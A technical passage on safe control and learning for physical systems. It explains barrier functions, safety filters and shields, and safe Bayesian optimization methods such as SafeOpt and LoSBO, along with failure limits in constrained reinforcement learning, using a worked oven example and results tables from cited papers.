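At 380 °F with r = 6, b is 8, and γ = 0.5 allows a heater setting of up to 0.5. If the controller always uses the highest setting allowed, b goes from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, and the temperature approaches 400 °F without passing it. Other values of γ spend the same margin at different speeds:

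| γ | Highest setting at b = 8 | b after one minute | b after five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The safe set is the same for every γ above zero. With γ = 1, the controller may heat at full power until the last possible minute, so a small model error is enough to break the limit. A low γ leaves time to notice an error, but the oven takes much longer to heat up.

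The original safety function g cannot replace b here because its next value, g − r, does not contain u. The heater affects the temperature only after a minute's delay. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) describes the same difficulty in mechanical systems, where safety usually concerns position but the motors change acceleration. The standard remedy is to combine the safety function with its rate of change, much as b combines T and r.

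### Safety filters and shields

A *safety filter* built on a barrier function usually replaces a learned policy's unsafe action with the nearest action that meets the condition. At b = 8 with γ = 0.5, the filter leaves a proposed heater setting of 0.3 unchanged and reduces 0.8 to 0.5. The policy can be any program, since the filter needs only the state and the proposed action.

Fisac and colleagues use a stricter switch. The learned policy can take any action while V is positive, and at the edge of the safe set the filter applies the action that raises V fastest. They tested it on a quadrotor whose policy began with every weight at zero, so the drone started by falling. Near the floor the filter applied full thrust, and the drone came to a hover just above the ground. It stayed there for a while because the policy kept commanding a descent and the filter kept overriding it. These overrides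 slowed the learning, since data from flight under the filter's control reveal little about the policy. After about 40 seconds the drone climbed under the policy's control, and after 60 it roughly followed its target path.

*Shields* are safety filters for systems with a finite number of states. Alshiekh and colleagues write the requirement in temporal logic and convert it into a game on a simplified model of the system, in which the environment and the controller take turns. An algorithm finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever the environment does. This region is the discrete counterpart of the set where V ≥ 0. The shield can give the learning algorithm a list of safe actions before each choice, or check each choice afterwards and replace it only if it is unsafe.

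Because the requirement is a logical formula, a shield can also enforce rules about sequences of actions. One example in the paper is a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If the oven's heater had only an on/off switch and had to stay on for three minutes, each use would lower b by 24. The shield would therefore refuse to switch it on at b = 20, although one or two minutes of heating would be safe. The guarantee holds only if the simplified model includes everything the real system might do.

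When the full safe set is too hard to compute, a *predictive safety filter*, described by Wabersich and Zeilinger, can check individual states as they arise. At every step, the filter searches for a plan that stays within all limits and ends in a small set already known to be safe. It chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the policy's proposed action, and applies that first action. The rest of the plan remains available as a backup at the next step. The designer only has to compute the small final set beforehand, and the system can move through every state from which such a plan exists.

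### Policies that learn with a filter

A policy that always trains behind a filter may never learn to be safe on its own. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues therefore combine two methods during training. A barrier filter corrects unsafe actions, and the reward falls whenever the policy proposes an action that needs correcting. They compared the combination with each method alone on a simulated task, in which a point had to reach a goal among obstacles. These are the success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

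| Training method | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no safety measures, because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Training with the reward alone produced a policy almost as good as training with both the reward and the filter, though the gap grew from about 1 to 4 percentage points when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. The filter also prevented collisions during training.

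Yang, Werner and colleagues also trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. For walking, the barrier function was the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the radii of the robot and obstacle. The robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk straight at them. For stairs, the function was the horizontal distance between the moving foot and the riser of the next step, because the toe often strikes the riser. The robot climbed steps 0.3 metres high, using only its sense of its own joints and movements. A policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet on the risers and stumbled.

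These demonstrations show good behaviour but do not guarantee it. In the simulated task, removing the filter from the best policy raised its failure rate from 1% to about 7%. The mathematical result also applies to a simplified robot that can change its velocity instantly, whereas a real humanoid has momentum, which works against the controller just as the oven's stored heat does. Reinforcement learning with state-wise constraints pursues the same aim by building the limit into the learning problem.

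### A safe set that is too small, or a model that is wrong

Suppose an engineer believes that full power adds 3 degrees per minute to the oven's heating rate, when it really adds 4. The engineer then designs the filter as if b falls by 6u. At b = 6 with γ = 1, the filter allows full power for a minute. b drops to −2 and the oven ends at 402 °F, even though the filter worked as designed. If the engineer assumes 6 degrees per minute to be careful, the filter allows only half power in the same state, although three quarters would be safe.

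Fisac and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that every designer faces. A wide range for the disturbance shrinks the safe set, possibly to nothing, and a narrow one may leave out disturbances that actually occur. Their framework lets the drone revise the range in flight. In one test, the first revision used only 10 seconds of data and produced a safe set that was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new range, and the filter kept it away from the ground until a second revision, after 20 seconds of data, produced a smaller set.

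With the check that caught this error, the filter takes over if V reaches zero or if the probability that the model is right at the current state falls below a chosen level. To test it, the researchers pointed a fan at a quadrotor flying near the floor. The quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow. The check uses only the current state, so by itself it guarantees only that V will probably not fall at that moment. If the barrier function is a neural network, its errors add to the model's.

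A controller can enlarge its safe set by exploring, but it may only collect data inside its current set. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies how far this process can go. Its model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and the *feasible zone* contains the state-action pairs that remain safe whichever of these next states occur. The paper assumes a limit L on how quickly the system's response can change from one state to another, so data from inside the zone also rule out some possible next states for pairs outside it. The zone can then grow, which provides new data. The process stops when neither the zone nor the model can improve.

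Yang, Zheng and Li tested the method in simulation and recorded no violations. For a cart-like system with position and speed, the zone grew to the largest possible size in eight rounds. For a pendulum, it stopped at 52% of that size. The results depended heavily on what the researchers assumed at the start:

| Assumption for the cart-like system | Share of the largest zone |
|---|---|
| L = 1.73 (the true value) | 100% |
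| L = 1.90 | 100% |
| L = 2.00 | 1.08% |
| True L, but a smaller region known exactly at the start | 0.44% |

Overestimating L by just 16% stopped exploration almost immediately. Yang, Zheng and Li suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the zone becomes useful, but the guarantee fails if the estimate drops below the true value. Nobody knows that value exactly for most real machines, so an engineer who lowers the estimate to get a robot moving cannot be sure when to stop.

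### Learning which states can be saved

Heim and colleagues try to learn the viability kernel without a model of the system. Their *safety measure* for a state is the amount of actions that keep the system viable from there. In the toy spaceship, it is 1 in state 3, where only one action works, and 0 in state 4. For the oven, it is the size of the range of heater settings with 8u ≤ b. At b = 4, settings up to 0.5 are viable, so the measure is 0.5. In a lost state it is 0. Unlike a distance to the failure set, the measure shows how precise the controller has to be.

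The algorithm learns the measure from experience. After each action it records a 0 if the system failed, and otherwise the estimated measure of the state it reached. Once the algorithm has learned that every action in a state leads to failure, it also gives a 0 to actions that lead into that state, so the zeros gradually spread backward to earlier states. A Gaussian process extends the estimates to untried actions, and the algorithm picks the most uncertain action among those that are probably safe.

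Heim and colleagues deliberately started a simulation of the continuous spaceship with a bad estimate. After 250 samples, the learned set was close to the true one, and about 20 samples (8%) had ended in failure. A simulated running robot also failed in 8% of 500 samples. Most of its failures occurred along one edge of the viable set, where the measure drops suddenly and the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption is false. Along the other edges, the measure shrinks gradually, so the algorithm could locate the boundary with few or no falls.

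A designer using this method needs a way to recognise failure, but doesn't need an accurate model of the system or a measured distance to the failure set. The designer must still choose a starting estimate, the settings of the Gaussian process, two confidence levels and a target minimum for the safety measure during exploration. Because the method assumes so little about the system, it provides no safety guarantee until the measure has converged. Heim and colleagues recommend it for systems where failures are costly but not critical, such as small legged robots. Forty failures may be acceptable for such a robot but would not be for a car.

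### When no safe action is left

A barrier condition is useful only if the actuators can satisfy it. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test of this for systems with several actuators, such as an aircraft whose control surfaces have limited range and speed. The test adds up each actuator's maximum contribution within its limits and compares the total with what the condition requires. If the total is large enough, the paper's algorithm finds the permitted input closest to the requested one within a known maximum number of steps. If the total is too small, the filter reports that no safe input exists, whereas an ordinary numerical solver may be unable to tell whether none exists or it failed to find one.

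Passing the test now does not mean that the system will pass it later, as Autenrieb and colleagues point out. Suppose that the oven's engineer looks only one minute ahead and uses h = 400 − T − r in place of b, with γ = 1. The filter then only requires the next h to be zero or positive. Starting at 380 °F with r = 8, this happens:

| Minute | T (°F) | r | h | b | Settings the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
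| 0 | 380 | 8 | 12 | 4 | Up to 1, and the policy uses 1 |
| 1 | 388 | 8 | 4 | −4 | Only 0 |
| 2 | 396 | 4 | 0 | −4 | None |

The filter found a permitted setting in the first two minutes, but its first decision had already made failure certain, and the oven went on to reach 404 °F. The value of b shows the mistake immediately. If the oven had a cooling fan, the controller might still have prevented the failure at minute 2, so h might be an adequate barrier function for a different machine.

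An unexpected disturbance can push a system outside the safe set of even a well-designed filter. A predictive filter then cannot find a plan that meets its limits, so it returns no action. Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this by allowing plans to exceed the limits but penalizing the violations. Their filter first finds the plan with the smallest total violation, then chooses the action closest to the policy's action that needs no larger violation. Allowing violations does not by itself ensure that the system returns to safety, so they also tighten the limits toward the end of the plan and place a barrier function on its last state. They prove that the system then returns toward the safe set if the model is accurate and the system has not strayed too far.

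The total violation treats all limits as something to exceed as little as possible, but some violations are much worse than others. A battery pack with one burning cell is in trouble, and a pack in which the fire has spread is a catastrophe. Moon and colleagues use *graceful* for a controller that keeps the second from happening once the first has occurred. They define two thresholds and rescale the safety function so that it equals 0 at the first and −1 at the second. Their condition on this function h is

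rate of change of h ≥ −γ h/(h + 1).

An ordinary barrier has −γh on the right-hand side. The two versions are almost the same near h = 0, but the recovery rate required by the graceful one grows without limit as h approaches −1. Suppose an oven's first threshold is 380 °F and its second is 400 °F, with γ = 0.1 per minute. At 390 °F, the ordinary barrier requires the oven to cool by 1 °F per minute and the graceful one by 2 °F per minute. At 398 °F, the required rates are 1.8 and 18 °F per minute.

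Moon and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated object moving toward a wall at 25 metres per second. The first threshold was two metres from the wall, and the second was the wall. With an ordinary barrier, the object hit the wall when it started four metres away, even though the simulation placed no limit on acceleration. At that distance, the barrier's guarantee covered speeds only up to 9 metres per second. The graceful controller stopped the object before it hit the wall, even when it started one metre away.

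To do so, it used peak accelerations between 200 and 5,500 metres per second squared, depending on the starting point and the tuning. The controller's design accounts for some of this, but no controller could have stopped in time with ordinary brakes. Stopping from 25 metres per second within four metres takes a constant deceleration of at least 78 metres per second squared, and a car braking on a dry road reaches about 10. A car in that position would already be outside its viability kernel. To stay inside it, the driver would have had to start braking more than 31 metres from the wall.

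## Keeping performance above a floor while tuning a controller

A safety filter corrects a controller while the machine is running, but engineers usually tune a controller between trials. For each trial, they choose the settings, run the machine and compute one score from the recording. If a low score means the trial was dangerous, the tuning method must keep every trial's score above a performance floor, including trials run only to gather information.

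For example, an oven's controller might have one adjustable setting, the gain a, which determines how strongly the heater reacts to a temperature error. The score J(a) is the fraction of a bake that the oven spends within ten degrees of 200 °F. The floor is 0.5, so the safety function is g(a) = J(a) − 0.5. J is unknown beforehand, and each bake gives one noisy measurement of J(a) for the gain used.

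### One round of SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for this problem, in 2015. It starts from an *initial safe set*, which contains one or more settings that the engineer already knows to be above the floor, such as the factory gain. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the scores measured so far. For every possible setting, this model gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, from which SafeOpt computes a range:

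lower bound = μ − βσ, upper bound = μ + βσ.

The number β determines how wide the range is. A gain with μ = 0.75 and σ = 0.1 has a lower bound of 0.55 at β = 2. This is above the floor, so SafeOpt certifies the gain as safe to try. At β = 3, the lower bound is 0.45, which is below the floor, so SafeOpt cannot try the gain.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, certify every setting whose own lower bound reaches the floor. The original SafeOpt also uses a limit L on how steeply the score can change. It certifies a setting if the lower bound of a safe neighbour, minus L times the distance between the two, is still at or above the floor. Suppose that L = 2 and β = 2, and that the oven has five possible gains. After a few bakes at and around 0.3, the model might look like this:

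| Gain | μ | σ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.62 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.98 | No |

Both rules give the same answer here. Under the original rule, the gain of 0.3 certifies its two neighbours, because 0.70 − 2 × 0.1 is exactly 0.5.

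SafeOpt then looks for certified gains that are worth a trial. A *possible maximizer* is a certified gain that could still be the best, meaning its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound, 0.70. The gains 0.3 and 0.4 qualify, but 0.2 does not, since it scores 0.68 at most. A *possible expander* is a certified gain at which a good score would certify a new gain. If 0.4 scored 0.95, the gain of 0.5 would have to score at least 0.95 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.75, so 0.4 is a possible expander. The gain of 0.2 is not, because even a score of 0.68 would guarantee only 0.48 at 0.1.

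Among the maximizers and expanders, SafeOpt tries the gain with the widest range of possible scores, which is 0.4. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer that chooses the highest upper bound would have picked 0.5, which might score 0.42. If the bake at 0.4 narrows the range for that gain to 0.81–0.89, then a gain of 0.5 must score at least 0.61. SafeOpt then adds 0.5 to the safe set and starts the next round.

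### What the guarantee covers

If β is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the ranges contain the true score at every setting in every round, and no trial falls below the floor. The probability δ applies to the whole tuning run, so with δ = 0.01, a run has at most a 1% chance of containing any failed trials.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) sets out what this guarantee assumes. The initial settings must be safe, L must limit the slope, and the measurement noise must stay within known statistical limits. The engineer must also know an upper limit on the score function's *norm*, a measure of its complexity, and this is the hardest requirement to meet.

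Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the score. Physical limits such as 400 °F require the separate safety functions in the later version of SafeOpt.

SafeOpt also finds only the best setting it can reach from the initial safe set. Suppose gains between 0.2 and 0.5 score at least 0.6, gains around 0.7 score 0.3, and a gain of 0.9 scores 0.98. SafeOpt returns the best gain below 0.7, because to reach 0.9 it would have to test gains around 0.7, which score below the floor. With a floor of 0.25, it could test those gains and reach 0.9, so the floor also determines which optimum SafeOpt finds.

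The floor must also be below the initial controller's performance, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out. If the factory gain scores exactly 0.6 and L is 2, a floor of 0.5 certifies gains up to 0.05 away, but a floor of 0.6 certifies no new gains, so the search never begins.

### From the quadrotor to GoSafe

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small commercial quadrotor, and all 30 flights stayed above the performance floor. They tuned two gains of its position controller, with 100 possible values for each, which gave 10,000 combinations. They deliberately included some that were certain to crash the quadrotor. A standard Bayesian optimizer would have started with one of these, because the model was most uncertain there.

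SafeOpt tested gains close to the initial ones in its first three flights, until the model had established a small safe region. It then took larger steps to expand that region, and finally concentrated on its best part. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 and dropped the slope limit L, which they regarded as one more parameter to tune.

Thirty successful flights are encouraging but limited evidence. If each flight had carried an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance of all thirty succeeding would have been 21%. Researchers have since used SafeOpt and its variants to tune legged robots, industrial drives, and deep brain stimulation. In deep brain stimulation, the score is the patient's response, and a failed trial harms the patient.

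GoSafe, which Baumann, Marco and colleagues published in 2021, can cross gaps that stop SafeOpt. SafeOpt uses only the score at the end of a trial. GoSafe monitors the state during the trial, so it can try a setting that it has not certified. If the state nears the edge of the region from which a known safe backup controller can recover, the backup takes over. For the oven, the backup could switch off the heater before b, the margin left after subtracting the heat still on its way, falls below zero. GoSafe could then test the gain of 0.9 without first testing the bad gains in between.

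This protection suits limits that apply at every moment, such as 400 °F. It cannot enforce a floor on the score of a whole trial, since a bake that the backup controller cuts short may well score below 0.5. It also requires the engineer to measure the state fast enough and to know which states the backup works from.

### How large β has to be

Most experimenters set β to 2, and some use 3 or 4. If the statistical model is correct, a range of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction contains a single unknown value about 95% of the time. SafeOpt's safety guarantee requires much more, because the ranges have to hold at all settings and in all rounds at once. They also have to hold for the one function that describes the engineer's machine, which may not resemble a typical function from the model.

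One widely used formula for a valid β is

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B is an upper limit on the norm of the score function, R describes the size of the noise, and γ is the largest amount of information that the measurements so far could hold about the function. Since the second term is never negative, β is always at least B. For the oven, if β is 2, a gain with a predicted score of 0.75 clears the floor of 0.5 once σ falls to 0.125. If B is 10, σ has to fall to 0.025 or less.

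The full name of the norm is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm. It depends on the *kernel*, the part of the Gaussian process that specifies how similar the scores at two settings should be. In the common kernels this similarity, ρ, is 1 for identical settings and approaches 0 for distant ones. A function has a large norm if it changes a lot between settings that the kernel treats as similar. For example, any function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another has a norm of at least √(2/(1 − ρ)):

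| Similarity ρ of the two settings | Smallest possible norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 10 |

### What happens when β is too small

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 noisy data sets, fitted the model and checked whether the range at β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the range missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the result depended heavily on the function.

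A range can be wrong without causing an accident, for instance if it is wrong only far above the floor. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function, for 20 trials per run. They placed the floor slightly below each function's average value and gave the algorithm a correct slope limit. They compared the usual β = 2 with values of β that they computed from the theory, using a norm limit that was too low, correct or too high, and δ = 0.01:

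| | β = 2 | Norm limit 2.5 | Norm limit 10 (correct) | Norm limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the floor, average | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0 | 0 |
| Same, for the worst function | 2,862 of 10,000 | 1,338 of 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

The final performance shows how far the algorithm climbed from the floor (0%) toward the function's maximum (100%).

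The two rows on broken floors support very different conclusions. With the norm understated as 2.5, the average of 0.859% is below the permitted 1%, so a test based only on averages would have missed the problem. But an engineer tunes one machine, which corresponds to one function. If that function resembles the worst of the 100, more than 13% of tuning runs will break the floor.

With the correct norm, no run fell below the performance floor, but in 30% of runs the algorithm could not certify anything new and never started. Doubling the norm limit as a precaution raised the share of runs that never started to 68%. An engineer who does not know the norm therefore cannot simply choose a very high limit.

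Other model settings also matter. The kernel's *length scale* is the distance over which the model expects the score to change noticeably. When Fiedler and colleagues made it four times too long in another experiment, SafeOpt again broke the floor. It is unclear how often this happened, because they report failures in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs (943 of 10,000) for the worst function, whose failure rate cannot be lower than the average. According to Stenger and colleagues, an experimental group also traced real safety violations to wrong model settings. Many groups now fix these settings before tuning starts, although it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

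### Why nobody knows the norm

A finite number of measurements can give a lower bound on the norm, but not an upper bound. If two settings with a similarity of 0.98 score 1 and −1, the norm is at least 10. It could still be larger, because the function might have a narrow spike between two tested settings.

Engineering knowledge does not help much either. An engineer may know the heater's power and the oven's heat loss, but Fiedler and colleagues found no method that turns such facts into a numerical limit on the norm in realistic cases. Mathematicians can describe the norm in many ways, for example as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, but these descriptions explain what makes it large or small without giving a number for a particular machine. The norm also depends on the kernel, so the same oven has a different norm if the engineer changes the kernel.

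The dangerous settings can also account for most of the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from the target by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999 it slowly approaches the target, and with 1.0001 it moves away exponentially. A tiny change in the setting thus causes a huge change in the score, and a valid norm limit has to allow for this change even if the algorithm never tries settings near it.

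*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that nobody can at present ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice as long as they depend on a limit on the norm.

### Certifying settings with a slope limit

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues proposed an alternative called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It replaces the norm with a limit L on the slope of the score function and a limit E on the size of the measurement error, both of which have a direct meaning.

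Suppose that a trial at setting a gives a measurement y. The error is at most E, so the true score at a is at least y − E. The score can fall by at most L for each unit of distance, so at another setting a′ it is at least

y − E − L · |a − a′|.

LoSBO certifies a′ if this number is at or above the floor. Every trial therefore certifies all settings within a distance of

(y − E − floor) / L.

With y = 0.8, E = 0.05 and L = 2, a floor of 0.5 certifies gains up to 0.125 away. Raising the floor to 0.7 reduces the distance to 0.025, so the algorithm may need five times as many steps to cross the same range of gains. The other two numbers also affect the distance:

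| | Floor 0.5 | Floor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 2, E = 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| L = 4, E = 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 |
| L = 2, E = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last row matters because Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the largest possible error. Without the doubling, a trial with a true score of exactly 0.5 could give a measurement of 0.45, and an operator might stop the machine unnecessarily. But with the doubled E and a floor of 0.7, a measurement of 0.8 certifies only the setting that produced it.

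If L and E are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ. It also doesn't depend on β, because the Gaussian process is now used only to choose which certified setting to try next, not to determine which settings are safe. The engineer can therefore adjust β freely to speed up the search. In the experiments with the 100 functions, LoSBO used β = 2 and its performance never fell below the floor. Only 0.018% of its runs failed to start, and its final performance of 90.90% was higher than that of any version of SafeOpt.

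The comparison favours LoSBO somewhat, because the researchers could compute the steepest slope of each function and add 10%. On a real machine the slope limit is also an assumption, and setting it too low is dangerous. If the true limit in the oven example is 4 rather than 2, a gain that LoSBO certifies at a distance of 0.125 could score as little as 0.25. Estimating L from trials doesn't solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe. A cautiously high L limits exploration, because each trial then certifies only a small neighbourhood.

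Still, experience, physics or a good simulation can help an engineer reason about a slope, for example by judging how much the score could drop if the gain rose by 0.1. Engineers have no comparable way to reason about the norm. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating the slope with a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, and report that a Lipschitz-based method has already tuned the steering controller of a car.

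LoSBO has not been proven to find the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly on some unusual functions, although they did not encounter one. Like SafeOpt, it needs a grid of possible settings. With 100 values per parameter, the grid has 10,000 points for two parameters and ten billion for five. The region that LoSBO certifies is a collection of balls, one around each tested setting. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching inside each ball separately. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with up to ten parameters.

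### Learning the range from data

Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope is usually as unknown as the norm. Their 2025 algorithm instead estimates the norm during tuning. After each trial, it generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements, allowing for noise, and calculates the norm of each. It then uses one of the highest norms as its limit. With the paper's settings, nearly 80 of the functions may have norms above this limit. With few measurements, the random functions vary widely and the limit is high. The limit tightens as data accumulate.

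In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for only two. The algorithm then tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, which balances upright on the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. All 30 trials were safe, and the controller improved considerably. The algorithm can also estimate a separate norm for the neighbourhood of each tested setting, so a steep drop in performance in one region no longer restricts exploration everywhere. This helped in simulations with six and eight parameters, where SafeOpt could not explore at all because its grid was too coarse.

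The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. With the paper's settings, a tuning run stays above the floor with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This bound holds with 99% confidence because it depends on a random sample of functions. It also requires the norm of the true function to be a typical draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption about the function made before any data arrive. The engineer has to accept a procedure for generating plausible functions instead of guessing a number.

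*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random functions but drops the norm. The lowest and highest values of these functions at each setting are its lower and upper bounds, and the algorithm certifies a setting if its lower bound is at or above the floor. The engineer chooses what kind of functions to generate, which may include functions with jumps that a slope limit would rule out.

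The main difficulty is deciding how many functions to generate. In an example with 1,000 possible settings, the classical theory required 21,338 functions. A newer method first generates a smaller number and counts how many touch the edge of the range anywhere. Few did (28 in the final round), and the method could stop after 1,877 functions in total.

This algorithm also tuned a real Furuta pendulum. The arm and pendulum angles had separate limits, and none of the 20 trials broke either. That is much better than the guarantee requires, since it covers each trial separately and allows a 10% chance of failure in each. If the trials were independent and each carried the full 10% risk, the chance of completing all 20 without a failure would be only 12%. A guarantee for each trial therefore differs greatly from a guarantee for a whole tuning run, even though both papers describe their algorithms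 as safe with high probability.

### Are rules of thumb good enough?

Stenger and colleagues defend the common practice of fixing β on pragmatic grounds. They agree that it often invalidates the theory, but argue that it can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. Experiments by Fiedler and colleagues partly support this. At β = 2, about 96% of runs on the random functions stayed above the floor, and performance was better than with the correct norm.

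This defence works for a small drone above a soft floor, where a crash breaks a propeller, but it is much weaker for a chemical reactor or a patient. Fiedler and colleagues note that experimenters could in principle raise β until the failures stop, but the method is supposed to prevent those failures in the first place. They suggest calling this use of SafeOpt cautious optimization rather than safe optimization. The label matters because an engineer would expect a claim like "safe with probability 99%" to come from a calculation, and the choice of β = 2 is not based on one.

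A practical compromise is to treat β = 2 as a search heuristic and rely on something else for safety, such as a slope limit, a backup controller or a person with an emergency switch. The engineer can then evaluate that safeguard separately from the quality of the model.

### How many failed trials to allow

All these methods try to avoid every failure, which is not always sensible because a failed trial may only waste an afternoon, and it shows where the safety boundary is.

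The loosest rule is *constrained Bayesian optimization*, which requires only the final setting to satisfy the limits. One common version multiplies a setting's expected improvement by the probability that the setting is acceptable. Suppose one gain has an expected improvement of 0.10 and a 95% chance of being above the floor, while another has an expected improvement of 0.30 and a 50% chance. The products are 0.095 and 0.15, so the algorithm tries the second gain, which SafeOpt would reject.

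A *failure budget* allows a fixed number of failed trials. Stenger and colleagues place it between safe and constrained optimization. It suits an engineer who has three spare heating elements and can therefore burn out three. The algorithm can risk failure where it would be most informative, such as beyond a gap that SafeOpt could not cross. Once the budget is used up, tuning must either stop or follow the strict rule, which relies on assumptions about norms or slopes.

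The engineer can also tolerate a certain fraction of failures. SAFE-BOCP (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) allows this by using *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that adjust the width of a range according to how often it has missed the true value. A simplified version for a tolerated fraction of 10% keeps a caution level c that starts at 0. Each failed trial raises c by 0.9 and each safe trial lowers it by 0.1. The algorithm uses a larger β when c is higher, and while c is 2 or more, it tries only settings from the initial safe set.

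A short calculation shows why this limits the failures whatever the score function looks like. After T trials with F failures,

c = 0.9F − 0.1(T − F) = F − 0.1T.

A failure can happen only while c is below 2, and it adds 0.9, so c always stays below 2.9. The number of failures F in T trials is therefore less than 0.1T + 2.9. That allows at most 7 failures in 50 trials and 52 in 500, so the allowed fraction approaches 10% as tuning continues. The argument doesn't require a norm or slope limit, but it does require an initial setting that never fails and a reliable way to recognise failures. The bound also allows several failures in a row at the start.

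These are the consequences for an oven:

| Rule | Failures allowed in 50 trials | Failures allowed in 500 trials | What the engineer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0 | 0 | A safe initial setting, and a limit on the norm or the slope |
| Budget of three | 3 | 3 | How to recognise a failure, and what to do when the budget is gone |
| Fraction of 10%, as above | 7 | 52 | A safe initial setting, and how to recognise a failure |
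| Final setting only | Any number | Any number | How to recognise a failure |

The table assumes that a failed trial still produces a score. If the machine crashes before the trial ends, the algorithm may have only the crash to learn from, and the failure threshold is sometimes unknown.

A budget and a fraction both count all failures equally, so a bake that scores 0.49 uses up as much of the budget as one that scores 0.05. The floor also affects how long the budget lasts. If the engineer raises it from 0.5 to 0.7, a bake that scores 0.6 becomes a failure, and three such bakes exhaust the budget even though the oven's behavior has not changed.

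An engineer who measures performance and physical danger with separate functions can apply a different rule to each. For the oven, the engineer could reasonably let one bake in ten score below 0.5 but allow none to exceed 400 °F. The tuning algorithm could then learn from burnt bread without risking the heating element.

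## Cost limits and failure probabilities in reinforcement learning

A tuning algorithm gets one score per bake and can count the bakes that fail. A reinforcement learning policy acts many times during each bake and may overheat the oven at only some of those moments. The engineer therefore has to decide how to combine unsafe moments within a bake, and how to combine the results across bakes.

Suppose the oven's controller sets the heater power 1,000 times during an hour-long bake. Each setting is one *step*, and each bake is one *episode*. A step has a cost of 1 if the temperature is above 400 °F and 0 otherwise, so an episode's total cost C is its number of unsafe steps.

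### Four ways to limit failure

In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the standard setting for safe reinforcement learning, the policy earns as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays within a limit d:

E[C] ≤ d.

The expectation E averages over all the episodes that the policy might produce, with their different starting temperatures and disturbances.

A *chance constraint* limits the share of episodes that contain any failure at all:

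P(g ≥ 0 at every step) ≥ 1 − δ.

A *state-wise constraint* requires g ≥ 0 at every step of every episode. A *tail constraint* limits the cost of the worst episodes. It often uses the *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average cost of a chosen worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%.

In Safety Gymnasium, a popular set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, researchers often set d to 25, according to *SB-TRPO*. For the oven, this limit permits 25 unsafe steps, or 90 seconds above 400 °F, in every bake. It equally permits 2.5% of bakes to stay above 400 °F from start to finish, because 0.025 × 1,000 = 25. The table compares these two controllers with a third that rarely fails and recovers at once:

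| | 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 2.5% of episodes unsafe throughout | 2.5% of episodes with one unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Episodes with a failure | 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% | 25 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Cost limit of 25 | Met | Met | Met |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.05 | Broken | Met | Met |
| Limit of 100 on the worst 5% | Met | Broken | Met |
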